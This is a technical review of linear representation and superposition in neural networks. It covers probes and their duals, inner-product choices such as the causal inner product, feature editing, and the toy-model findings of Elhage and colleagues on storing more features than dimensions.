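The proofs of Jiang and colleagues, like the theory of Park, Choe and Veitch, cover only the last layer, but most of the evidence comes from earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. They also cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which both methods worked best at layer 15 of 28. Linear probes for places and dates stop becoming more accurate about halfway through the network. Counterexamples, such as spiral arrangements of numbers, most often come from the last layer.

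Probe accuracy doesn't always decline in later layers. In Othello-GPT, the "mine" and "yours" probes were 99.0% accurate at layer 4, 99.6% at layer 6 and 99.5% at layer 7. Accuracy levelled off, but it still wasn't highest at the last layer.

At any layer, adding αv to the activations, where α is now just a chosen amount, raises their dot product with v by α|v|². This follows from the definition of a dot product, so it doesn't show that training would produce a meaningful v in a middle layer, or that later layers would respond to it. The last-layer proofs don't justify steering at layer 15, for example, because nobody has proved the same result for that layer.

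Yang and colleagues found that alignment in a deep linear network either rises or falls steadily from the inputs to the last hidden layer. It rises when the outputs are more cleanly structured than the inputs, and they observed such a rise in small image classifiers and in DINOv3, a large vision model. A steady rise or fall has no peak in the middle layers, where language models often show their clearest linear structure. The two sets of findings don't strictly contradict each other, because alignment and probe accuracy are different measures, but no current theory explains why language models so often peak in the middle.

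## Why orthogonal directions make features easy to read

Linear probes work as well as they do because a dot product can separate features that a layer has added together. How cleanly it separates them depends on the angles between the vectors. Suppose the activation vector is f = z_1 a_1 + ... + z_m a_m, and the probe b_i should return z_i. The dot product of b_i with a sum is the sum of its dot products with the parts, so

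b_i · f = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i · a_j).

The first term contains the feature the probe should measure. The rest is *interference*, the contribution of the other active features. The reading is correct on every input if b_i · a_i is 1 and b_i · a_j is 0 for every other feature j.

If the representation vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, each one can serve as its own probe. Setting b_i = a_i makes the first term equal to z_i and the interference zero. A researcher who has found the direction for French can then read that feature without knowing the directions of any other features in the layer.

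### Reading features that overlap

A linear probe can read features exactly even if they aren't orthogonal, but the probe then can't be the feature's own representation vector. Suppose the French feature has the representation vector a_1 = (1, 0) and the question feature has a_2 = (0.5, 0.866), which also has length 1 and is 60 degrees from a_1. A French question has both features at 1, so f = a_1 + a_2 = (1.5, 0.866). Using each representation vector as its own probe gives 1.5 for both features instead of 1, because each reading includes half of the other feature's value.

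The probes b_1 = (1, −0.577) and b_2 = (0, 1.155) give exactly 1 and 1. Each is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector and has a dot product of 1 with its own. Such probes are called *dual* to the representation vectors. They exist whenever the representation vectors are linearly independent, that is, when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To find b_i, one subtracts from a_i the weighted sum of the other representation vectors that is closest to a_i, then rescales the result so that its dot product with a_i is 1. In matrix form, B = A(A^T A)^−1, which gives B^T A = I, the identity matrix.

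The rescaling amplifies noise, meaning variation in the activations that the listed features don't account for. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the part of a_1 at right angles to a_2 has length sin θ, so the dual probe has length 1/sin θ. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the output of a probe of length L contains noise with standard deviation Lσ.

| Angle between the two features | Error from using a_1 as its own probe when the other feature is at 1 | Length of the dual probe |
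|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 5.76 |

So a dual probe isn't always the better choice. If the second feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the dual probe has the lower mean squared error only when σ is below √p · sin θ. At 10 degrees, this threshold is 0.17 if the second feature is always active, but 0.017 if it is active on 1% of inputs. When the second feature is rare, it can be better to accept its occasional interference than to amplify the noise on every input.

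With more than two features, b_i can be long even when the angle between every pair of vectors is large. Its length depends on the angle between a_i and the whole space that the other vectors span, and that angle can still be small. For example, if three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane are each tilted out of the plane by 0.05 of their length, they become linearly independent and stay almost 120 degrees apart. Dual probes then exist, but each has length 6.7.

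Without the tilt, this is the earlier two-dimensional example, in which exact reading is impossible. Exact reading is also impossible whenever m exceeds d. At least one representation vector is then a weighted sum of others, and if its probe gives 0 for those others, it must also give 0 for the vector itself, when it should give 1. In matrix terms, exact reading requires B^T A to be the m × m identity, which has rank m, but the rank of B^T A can't exceed d. Sparsity doesn't make exact reading possible, because inputs with just one active feature already require every entry of B^T A to match the identity. It can help only if the probes are allowed some error.

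### A feature's probe need not resemble its representation vector

Researchers often measure interference by the dot products between representation vectors, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) does. This is correct if each feature's representation vector is also its probe. In general, the dot product of one feature's probe with another feature's representation vector has to be near zero. Garg and colleagues show that this condition places little constraint on the other angles, such as those between representation vectors.

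In their Proposition 9, they build a set of features that linear probes can read within any chosen tolerance on sparse inputs, although the geometry looks hopeless. They start with m + 2 vectors of length 1 that are nearly at right angles to each other: c_1, ..., c_m, plus two extra vectors, a* and b*. They then define

a_i = c_i + λa* and b_i = c_i + λb*,

where λ is a number that they can make large. Every representation vector contains the same large component a*, and every probe contains the same large component b*. When one multiplies out b_i · a_j, the terms with λ nearly disappear because a* and b* are almost at right angles to each other and to all the c vectors. What remains is c_i · c_j, which is 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise, so the probes work.

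With λ = 3, the cosine similarity between any two representation vectors is about 0.9, and so is the similarity between any two probes. The similarity between a feature's representation vector and its own probe is only about 0.1. Someone who looked only at the representation vectors would wrongly conclude that the features could not be read separately. The construction works even with more features than dimensions, although the proof requires more dimensions as λ grows.

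This arrangement needs long vectors. With λ = 3, the representation vectors and probes both have length of about 3.2, so the probes pick up 3.2 times as much noise as probes of length 1. Proposition 11 shows that limiting the lengths rules out the extreme cases. If no representation vector or probe is longer than γ, and every reading is within ε of the true value, the cosine similarity between a feature's representation vector and its probe must be at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, the two vectors converge to the same direction and different features become orthogonal. But the convergence is slow. Even with γ = 1, the proposition allows two features' representation vectors a cosine similarity of about 0.15 when ε is 0.01, and of over 0.5 when ε is 0.1.

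Sparse autoencoders learn an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each feature, and the two often differ. Garg and colleagues say this difference has caused confusion about which vector is the feature's "true" direction. In their framework, a feature has a probe vector, which corresponds to the encoder, and a representation vector, which corresponds to the decoder, and the two need not match.

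### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

Whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on the *inner product* used to multiply them. An inner product of u and v can be written as u^T M v, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive product with itself. For the dot product, M is the identity matrix.

Choosing M = (AA^T)^−1 makes the French and question vectors orthonormal, even though they are 60 degrees apart under the dot product. Multiplying a_1 by this M gives (1, −0.577), which is the dual probe b_1. Using a dual probe is therefore the same calculation as using the representation vector itself as the probe under a different inner product. Any d linearly independent vectors in d dimensions are orthonormal under some inner product, so the claim that a network's features are orthogonal means little unless it specifies the inner product and gives a reason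 for choosing it.

Cain tested how much the choice can matter in two small image classifiers. He multiplied the activations in the last hidden layer by an invertible matrix and built the inverse into the classifier that follows, so every prediction stayed the same. The cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors changed by an average of 0.13 in a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.05 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The ten nearest neighbours of each input also changed. In both networks, only about 72% of the neighbours on either the old or the new list were on both. The size of these changes depends on how strongly the matrix stretches the space. The interference b_i · a_j would not have changed, because the inverse in the probe cancels the matrix in the representation vector.

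### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for an inner product that reflects meaning. They worked at the last layer, where multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and all the context vectors by the matrix's inverse transpose leaves every word's score unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities computed from these scores, so it doesn't single out an inner product.

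They proposed using a *causal inner product*, which is an inner product that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely without changing the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't change to French and to Russian at once.

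Finding it from the definition would require good estimates of thousands of concept directions. Park and colleagues take a shortcut that needs only the unembedding matrix, the table of all the word vectors:

1. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on a separable concept. Learning that a word is French, for example, shouldn't help in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary and not running text, where French passages might happen to be mostly about men.
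2. They compute the covariance matrix of the word vectors, Cov(w), giving every word equal weight.
3. They set M to its inverse, so the inner product of two concept directions g and h is g^T Cov(w)^−1 h.

This amounts to *whitening* the word vectors (rescaling the space so that they spread equally in all directions) and then taking ordinary dot products. For example, if words in two dimensions have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The derivation leaves one scaling factor per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all these factors to 1 but acknowledge they have no principle for doing so.

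They tested the result on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 4,096 dimensions, using 27 concepts. Most came from the BATS analogy test, and others included four language pairs and a concept for common versus rare words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and they averaged the differences between the paired words' vectors to get its direction.

For 26 of the 27 concepts, the difference between the two words in a pair lined up with the average difference for the concept's other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but related concepts, such as different verb endings, overlapped.

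The ordinary dot product did almost as well as the causal inner product on LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers. They suggest this may reflect how training started or some implicit regularisation. But under the dot product, for example, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many concepts that should have been separate from it. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only the causal inner product captured the meanings of the concepts.

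### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

Golechha and Nandi objected in 2024 that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for LLaMA-2-7B. A similarity close to zero between two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to separate them.

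The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* develops the objection and argues that whitening strengthens it. If a vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented categories would then show the predicted geometry. Real vocabularies are larger, so the effect is only approximate, but it still appears in the post's experiments. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed much the same orthogonality as real ones, and so did an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers.

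The post also reports that words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, and argues that opposites should instead point in opposite directions. This argument is less convincing than the results for random categories, because a direction for sadness might reasonably give a reading near zero for any word that isn't about sadness, including words for joy.

The overlap between related concepts may also come partly from how the differences are calculated. The differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" both contain the vector for "accept". Even if the three word vectors had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, the two differences would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Concepts whose word pairs share words will therefore look related even in a random matrix.

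The objection doesn't explain why different word pairs for the same concept differ in similar directions. If word vectors were random, the difference between "king" and "queen" would not tend to line up with the average difference for other male–female pairs, yet such differences did line up for nearly every concept. So the experiment is still good evidence that concepts have consistent directions in the space of word vectors, though it is poor evidence that training makes separable concepts orthogonal.

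*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up paper by Park et al. that Lee and colleagues describe as a response, extended the framework to concepts without natural opposites, such as "is an animal". Park et al. tested it on over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Their theory predicts that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal", and the measured cosine similarity was close to zero.

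Lee and colleagues don't think the comparison with a random vector r in place of "animal" is conclusive. In high dimensions, the product of the mammal vector with r is close to zero, so the product of (mammal − r) with r is about −|r|². The random control therefore fails the test because r has a nonzero length. A reader commenting on the *Intricacies* post also points out that the words used to calculate the animal direction include all the mammals, so some relationship between the two is built in. The reader raises the same doubt about the post's own experiment with random categories.

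Yao and colleagues see some progress in the dispute, because naming an inner product turns it into a precise question about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. Nobody has settled it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes the inner product an adjustable setting and tries both the ordinary inner product and one based on whitening.

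### Editing one feature can change the readings of others

Overlap also means that editing one feature can change others. Adding t units of a_j to the activations changes the reading of every other feature i by t(b_i · a_j), which is zero if the probe b_i is orthogonal to a_j. For such edits, the relevant probes are the weights that later layers use to read the activations, and researchers usually don't know what those are.

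The table shows the results of several edits applied to the earlier French question, with the two features 60 degrees apart. It lists the readings for later layers that use dual probes and for those that use the representation vectors as probes.

| Edit | French, dual probe | Question, dual probe | French, read with a_1 | Question, read with a_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
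| Add a_1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Add b_1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Project out a_1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Subtract a_1 once | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding the French representation vector changes only the French reading if later layers use dual probes, but it also raises the question reading by 0.5 if they use the representation vectors. Adding the French probe b_1 changes only the French reading if later layers use the representation vectors, but it also lowers the question reading by 2/3 if they use dual probes. Researchers do sometimes steer with probe weights. Yao and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues that adds both probe weights and steering vectors to activations.

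A common way to delete a feature is to project out its direction. Doing this for French removes everything along a_1, including the part that comes from the question feature. It subtracts 1.5 units of a_1 when only 1 unit came from French, so the dual probe for French then gives −0.5. For an English question, the probe's value would also fall from 0 to −0.5. To remove the right amount, one has to measure French with its dual probe and subtract that many units of a_1. Constructing the probe requires knowing the directions of the features that overlap with French.

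At the last layer, we know that the model reads features using the word vectors. Park and colleagues prove that a steering vector for one concept has a positive dot product with that concept's word direction and a dot product of zero with the word direction of every concept separable from it. The steering vector is therefore a dual vector, up to its length. For a concept with word direction g, the causal inner product gives such a vector as Cov(w)^−1 g.

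They tested these steering vectors on 15 prompts for which "king" was the most likely next word. Adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king". For the prompt "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word as they increased the size of the edit, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The change in the log-odds between two words at this layer is exactly the size of the edit times the causal inner product between g and the difference of the two word vectors. The small effect on capitalisation is therefore another measurement of near-orthogonality, and the objection about random vectors applies to it too.

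If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, an edit generally can't change one feature's reading without changing others. To change only the French reading, the edit has to be orthogonal to the probes of all the other features. If those probes span the whole space, only the zero vector meets this condition. In the earlier example with three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the probes that minimize the largest error point along the features' own vectors and have length 2/3. If later layers use those probes, adding one unit of the French vector raises the French reading by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3 each.

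## When a network stores more features than it has dimensions

Storing more features than dimensions makes each feature harder to read and edit, so it is not obvious why training would produce this arrangement. Researchers suspected superposition well before they could demonstrate it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 result by Arora and colleagues about words with several meanings. Under a simplified model of text, the embedding of such a word is approximately a sum of one vector per meaning, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. The embedding of "bank", for example, might be mostly a vector for financial institutions plus a smaller amount of a vector for riversides. Arora and colleagues recovered the separate vectors with *sparse coding*, which searches for a set of directions such that each data point is a sum of only a few.

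Elhage and colleagues know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial neural networks. Goh later explored the idea in other kinds of embeddings, and people studying polysemantic neurons separately arrived at a similar explanation. But as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had clearly demonstrated superposition in a trained network. This is difficult because the true features of a real network are unknown, so the team invented the features themselves.

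### The toy model

The data in *Toy Models of Superposition* consist of m independent features. Each value z_i is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These values represent the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature. The data reflect three assumptions about real features: most are rare, they outnumber the dimensions, and some matter more than others. In a network that classifies dog breeds, for example, detecting floppy ears matters more than detecting clouds. Each feature therefore has an importance I_i.

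A small network compresses the m values into d numbers, f = Az, and then tries to recover them. Elhage and colleagues compare two versions, which differ only in the last step:

- linear model: ẑ = A^T f + β
- ReLU output model: ẑ = ReLU(A^T f + β)

Here β is a list of biases, one per feature. Since the network reads with the transpose of the matrix it stores with, each feature's representation vector is also its probe. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it doesn't store. A negative bias can also push small false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Training adjusts A and β to reduce the average over all inputs of

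L = Σ_i I_i (z_i − ẑ_i)².

In the simplest demonstration, the ReLU model had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When all five were always active, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the vectors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their vectors arranged as a pentagon.

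Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 20 features and five dimensions, where each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. They judged whether a model had stored a feature by the length of its representation vector, which is close to 1 for a stored feature and 0 for a dropped one. The linear model stored exactly the five most important features, however sparse the data were. This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which data vary most. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active, but it stored more features as they became active less often. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and once the data were sparse enough, even the most important ones did too. Models with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

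*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model and distinguishes three outcomes. A network may store d or fewer features, in which case none of them need overlap. It may store more than d but still drop some of the m features, or it may store all m.

### Feature benefit and interference

A single ReLU makes this difference because it changes the cost of overlap. For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapt earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, which gives a loss proportional to

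Σ_i I_i (1 − |a_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (a_i · a_j)².

The first sum, called *feature benefit*, falls to zero as every representation vector approaches length 1, so it rewards storing features. The second sum, called *interference*, penalises every overlap between two vectors, whether their dot product is positive or negative.

With three equally important features in two dimensions and each I_i set to 1, dropping one feature and storing the other two at right angles gives a loss of 1, all from the first sum. Spacing three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees removes that loss, but each of the six ordered pairs now adds (−1/2)² = 1/4 to the interference, for a total of 1.5. Shortening the vectors to about 0.82 lowers the total to 1, the minimum for this arrangement. So storing the third feature does not reduce the linear model's loss, and if that feature were less important, dropping it would give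 a strictly lower loss. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a simplified version of the toy model, where the best loss of a linear network is of the same order as the best loss without superposition.

With a ReLU, the calculation depends on how many features are active. If only feature i is active, with value 1, its contribution to the loss is

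I_i (1 − ReLU(|a_i|² + β_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(a_i · a_j + β_j)².

A negative dot product now causes no error (as long as the bias is not positive), because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero, the correct value. In the triangle, one active feature produces readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. The linear model gained nothing from this arrangement, but with the ReLU it gives no error on inputs with one active feature.

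Errors return when several features are active at once. If two features in the triangle both have the value 1, each reading is only 1/2. If all three have the value 1, they cancel out, as in the earlier three-feature example, and every reading is 0. The error caused by sharing dimensions therefore depends on how often features are active together. With five independent features and p = 0.05, exactly one is active on 20% of inputs, and two or more are active on about 2%.

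In a pentagon, some interference is positive. Each vector is 72 degrees from its two neighbours, so with vectors of length 1, an active feature with value 1 gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31. A negative bias can remove this interference, but it also lowers correct readings. If the vectors have length 1.20 and every bias is −0.45, the network reads a single feature of value 1 correctly and gives zero for the others, but it reads a value of 0.5 as only 0.28. The trained models had a slight negative bias and vectors somewhat longer than 1.

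### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case in which a network can't give each feature its own dimension is two features and one dimension. Suppose both features have importance 1. Each has an average value of p/2 and an average square of p/3.

If the network stores one feature perfectly and drops the other, the best constant guess for the dropped feature is its mean. The expected squared error is then the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

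Alternatively, the network can set a_1 = 1 and a_2 = −1, so that f = z_1 − z_2. It reads the first feature as ReLU(f) and the second as ReLU(−f):

1. If only one feature is active, both readings are correct. For example, z_2 = 0.7 gives f = −0.7, and the readings are 0 and 0.7.
2. If both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. For example, 0.7 and 0.4 give f = 0.3, so the readings are 0.3 and 0, and both are off by 0.4.
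3. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Two features make this 1/3, and both are active with probability p², so the expected cost is p²/3.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of dropping one feature | Cost of storing them in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

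Storing two features in opposite directions produces less error than dropping one whenever p, the probability that a feature is active, is below 4/7, and this advantage grows as features become rarer. Dropping a feature causes error every time it is active, roughly in proportion to p, while sharing a dimension causes error only when both features are active.

The information would be much less useful to a linear probe. The best linear estimate of z_1 from z_1 − z_2 explains only half the variance in z_1, whatever the value of p. Shi and colleagues make the same point with yes-or-no features. As those features become rarer, the ReLU's readings come to explain nearly all the variance, but no linear readout explains more than half.

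Comparing two hand-picked solutions doesn't show what training will produce. In a comment on the Elhage paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for every choice of the two weights in a version of the model without biases. Many of the minima resembled the solutions above, though the best weights could differ in size. At p = 4/7, for example, making both vectors 6% longer reduces the loss from opposite storage by about 3%.

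McGrath also found a type of solution that Elhage and colleagues had not expected for uncorrelated features. When both features are important and often active, the two weights can be nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each. The network then outputs the average of the two features for both of them, so its output doesn't distinguish them. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network drops one feature and predicts its mean. A network without a bias can't predict the mean of a dropped feature, so dropping it gives an expected loss of p/3, and averaging is better.

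For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two separate minima, even if we count solutions that differ only in sign as the same. Sometimes far fewer starting points lead to the better minimum than to the worse one, so gradient descent may settle on the worse arrangement even with only two weights.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped how the solution a model learns changes with sparsity and importance. They kept the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The resulting *phase diagram* has three regions, in which the model drops the second feature, stores both features in the same dimension, or stores only the second.

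The costs above give approximate boundaries. If the second feature has importance I, storing the features in opposite directions costs (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second costs I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, sharing is cheaper when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The limit is 4/7 for equally important features but only 0.16 when either feature is ten times as important as the other, in which case the less important one is the one to drop. A network therefore shares a dimension most readily between features of similar importance.

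In the theoretical diagram, the best arrangement changes abruptly where the loss curves of different arrangements cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. The trained models also showed sharp boundaries, except for a blurred area where the three regions meet. In McGrath's solution, the best weights in that area change smoothly from one arrangement to another, which explains the blur. Elhage and colleagues found similar phase changes with three features in two dimensions, although their theoretical version left out the arrangement that stores all three together.

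### How the features share space

Larger sets of features can share dimensions in many ways. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the representation vectors, then divided 30 by this sum to get the dimensions per feature. As the data became sparser, this ratio stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the models stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along a shared dimension.

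To see how much space an individual feature gets, they defined its *dimensionality* as

D_i = |a_i|² / Σ_j (â_i · a_j)²,

where â_i is a_i rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network stores the feature. The denominator measures how many features share its direction. For three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so each feature has a dimensionality of 2/3. That makes sense, because three features share two dimensions equally.

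| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

(A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.)

When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature, the points clustered at these fractions. Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, studied the same quantity under the name "capacity". They proved that its sum over all stored features can't exceed the number of dimensions, as Shi and colleagues explain. Giving one feature more capacity therefore leaves less for the others.

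Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their repulsion. The toy model solves a similar problem, minimising interference instead of repulsion, if only one feature is active at a time, the biases are zero and all stored vectors have length 1.

Larger arrangements often consist of smaller ones at right angles to each other. Five electrons on a sphere, for example, form a triangle around the equator plus one point at each pole. The plot showed clusters at a dimensionality of 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair, rather than the 3/5 that each feature would have if all five had equal space. Features in separate groups don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up on one reading. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the learned vectors sometimes resemble an *equiangular tight frame*,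 an evenly spread set of vectors in which every pair has a dot product of the same size. The pair, triangle and tetrahedron all have this property, but the pentagon doesn't.

These regular shapes depend on the features having identical properties. Elhage and colleagues started with a pentagon in which every feature was active on 5% of inputs, then varied how often one feature was active. The other four vectors moved away from it when it was active more often and closer to it when it was active less often. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four vectors formed two opposite pairs. Correlations between features also distort the shapes.

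The shapes form in sudden steps during training. In a model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the dimensionality of some features jumped, and the loss dropped at the same moments. McGrath suggested that such jumps might happen when a solution moves between separate minima, like the ones he found in the smallest model.

### Replications and changes to the design

The toy results are easy to reproduce. Elhage and colleagues shared an early draft with outside researchers, who wrote their own code from its description:

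- Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research reproduced all the plots for the basic results and the phase diagrams, and the main plot for equally important features.
- McGrath reproduced the experiments on the basic results and the phase diagrams.
- Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI reproduced plots of the basic results, the clusters of dimensionality and the jumps during training.
- Marius Hobbhahn reproduced the basic results and the experiments with a ReLU on the hidden layer.

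These replications make a coding error unlikely, but they don't test whether the toy model resembles a real network. Changing the toy model's design changes some results. Sachan found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU model with one that has a quadratic objective, and it tended to put many features into one large group instead of several small shapes. In their model, whether features share dimensions depends on *kurtosis*, which measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. Partial sharing can be optimal only if the kurtosis exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution. For example, a feature that is nonzero with probability p, and then equally likely to be +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3.

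Adding a ReLU to the compressed layer creates a privileged basis, so features can line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained such models with ten features and five neurons. When features were frequently active, each neuron represented one feature. As features became sparser, some neurons represented several, and a single model could contain both kinds of neuron. Real networks contain a similar mixture, but the setup is artificial because the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task. If the hidden layer has a bias, the model learns to keep all the neurons positive, where the ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues also found superposition in a separate experiment where the network had to compute absolute values, a task that does need a hidden ReLU.

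Under some losses, a model can store more features than it has dimensions without an output ReLU. An exploratory experiment used a purely linear model with 100 features and two dimensions, and a loss that scored only one chosen feature per input, (z_t − ẑ_t)², where t is the chosen feature. Each of the other 99 features was present with probability 0.95, at a value of up to 0.1, while the chosen feature could go up to 1. The model still learned a direction for each of the 100 features. When the features were tested one at a time, the correct feature had the highest output for 31 of them.

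This loss removes most of the interference term that stops the ordinary linear model from storing extra features, but it also makes the task much easier. If only the chosen feature is ever active, 100 identical unit vectors would have zero loss, even though nobody could tell from the activations which feature was present. The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that superposition always requires a nonlinearity, but it is less informative about networks whose later layers also depend on which features are absent.

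Elhage and colleagues considered it "very unclear" which of their results carry over to real networks. They expected real networks in general to show superposition and to mix neurons that have one meaning with neurons that have several. They were much less sure about the jumps during training and about the geometry, which they described as almost "too elegant to be true". Two of the group, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later found that the geometric shapes often became cleaner when more features competed for space and when training lasted longer.

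### Overlap in a language model's last layer

Language models would benefit greatly from sharing dimensions among features. Elhage and colleagues point out that these models can produce facts about people of modest fame, such as some of the paper's own authors, who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. In the toy model, sharing dimensions adds the least error for features this rare. This benefit doesn't show that training actually leads language models to share dimensions.

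A language model's last layer has one vector for every token in its vocabulary, so it can have many more vectors than dimensions. LLaMA-2-7B has nearly eight times as many. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and asked whether overlap between their vectors could explain why wider models have lower loss. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d. If overlap causes the loss, the loss should fall roughly as 1/d, and it did in their toy model when the network stored most features.

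Shi and colleagues then fitted the relationship between width, d, and loss in open-weight language models. They found that the loss fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted −1. Doubling the width would thus cut the width-dependent part of the loss by 47% instead of the predicted 50%.

This is suggestive, but an exponent close to −1 could have other causes. The study measured overlap only in the last layer, where engineers set the number of tokens in advance, so it doesn't count the features that a model learns in earlier layers. The toy model's prediction also changes if feature frequencies fall off steeply enough, although Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies were in the range where it should hold.

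### What neurons and sparse autoencoders can show

Polysemantic neurons were the original reason for suspecting superposition in other layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on language models, limiting each probe to a few neurons. In early layers, no single neuron identified certain features well, such as particular two-word phrases. Several neurons together could identify such a phrase, even though each also responded to many unrelated phrases.

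Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, but orthogonal feature vectors at an angle to the neuron axes would produce them too. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights may assign several features to one neuron by chance, and some forms of regularisation or noise then keep them there. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

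Sparse autoencoders seem to give more direct evidence, because they produce directions that researchers can count. Anthropic researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activation vectors have far fewer dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls such results "direct empirical evidence for superposition" and concludes that the features must be nearly orthogonal.

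Those directions imply superposition if each one is a separate feature of the model, but their number depends partly on the size researchers choose for the sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several. They also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The number of directions also doesn't show that they are nearly orthogonal. When there are more vectors than dimensions, some must overlap, but many could be crowded around the same few directions, as one would expect if the autoencoder had split features.

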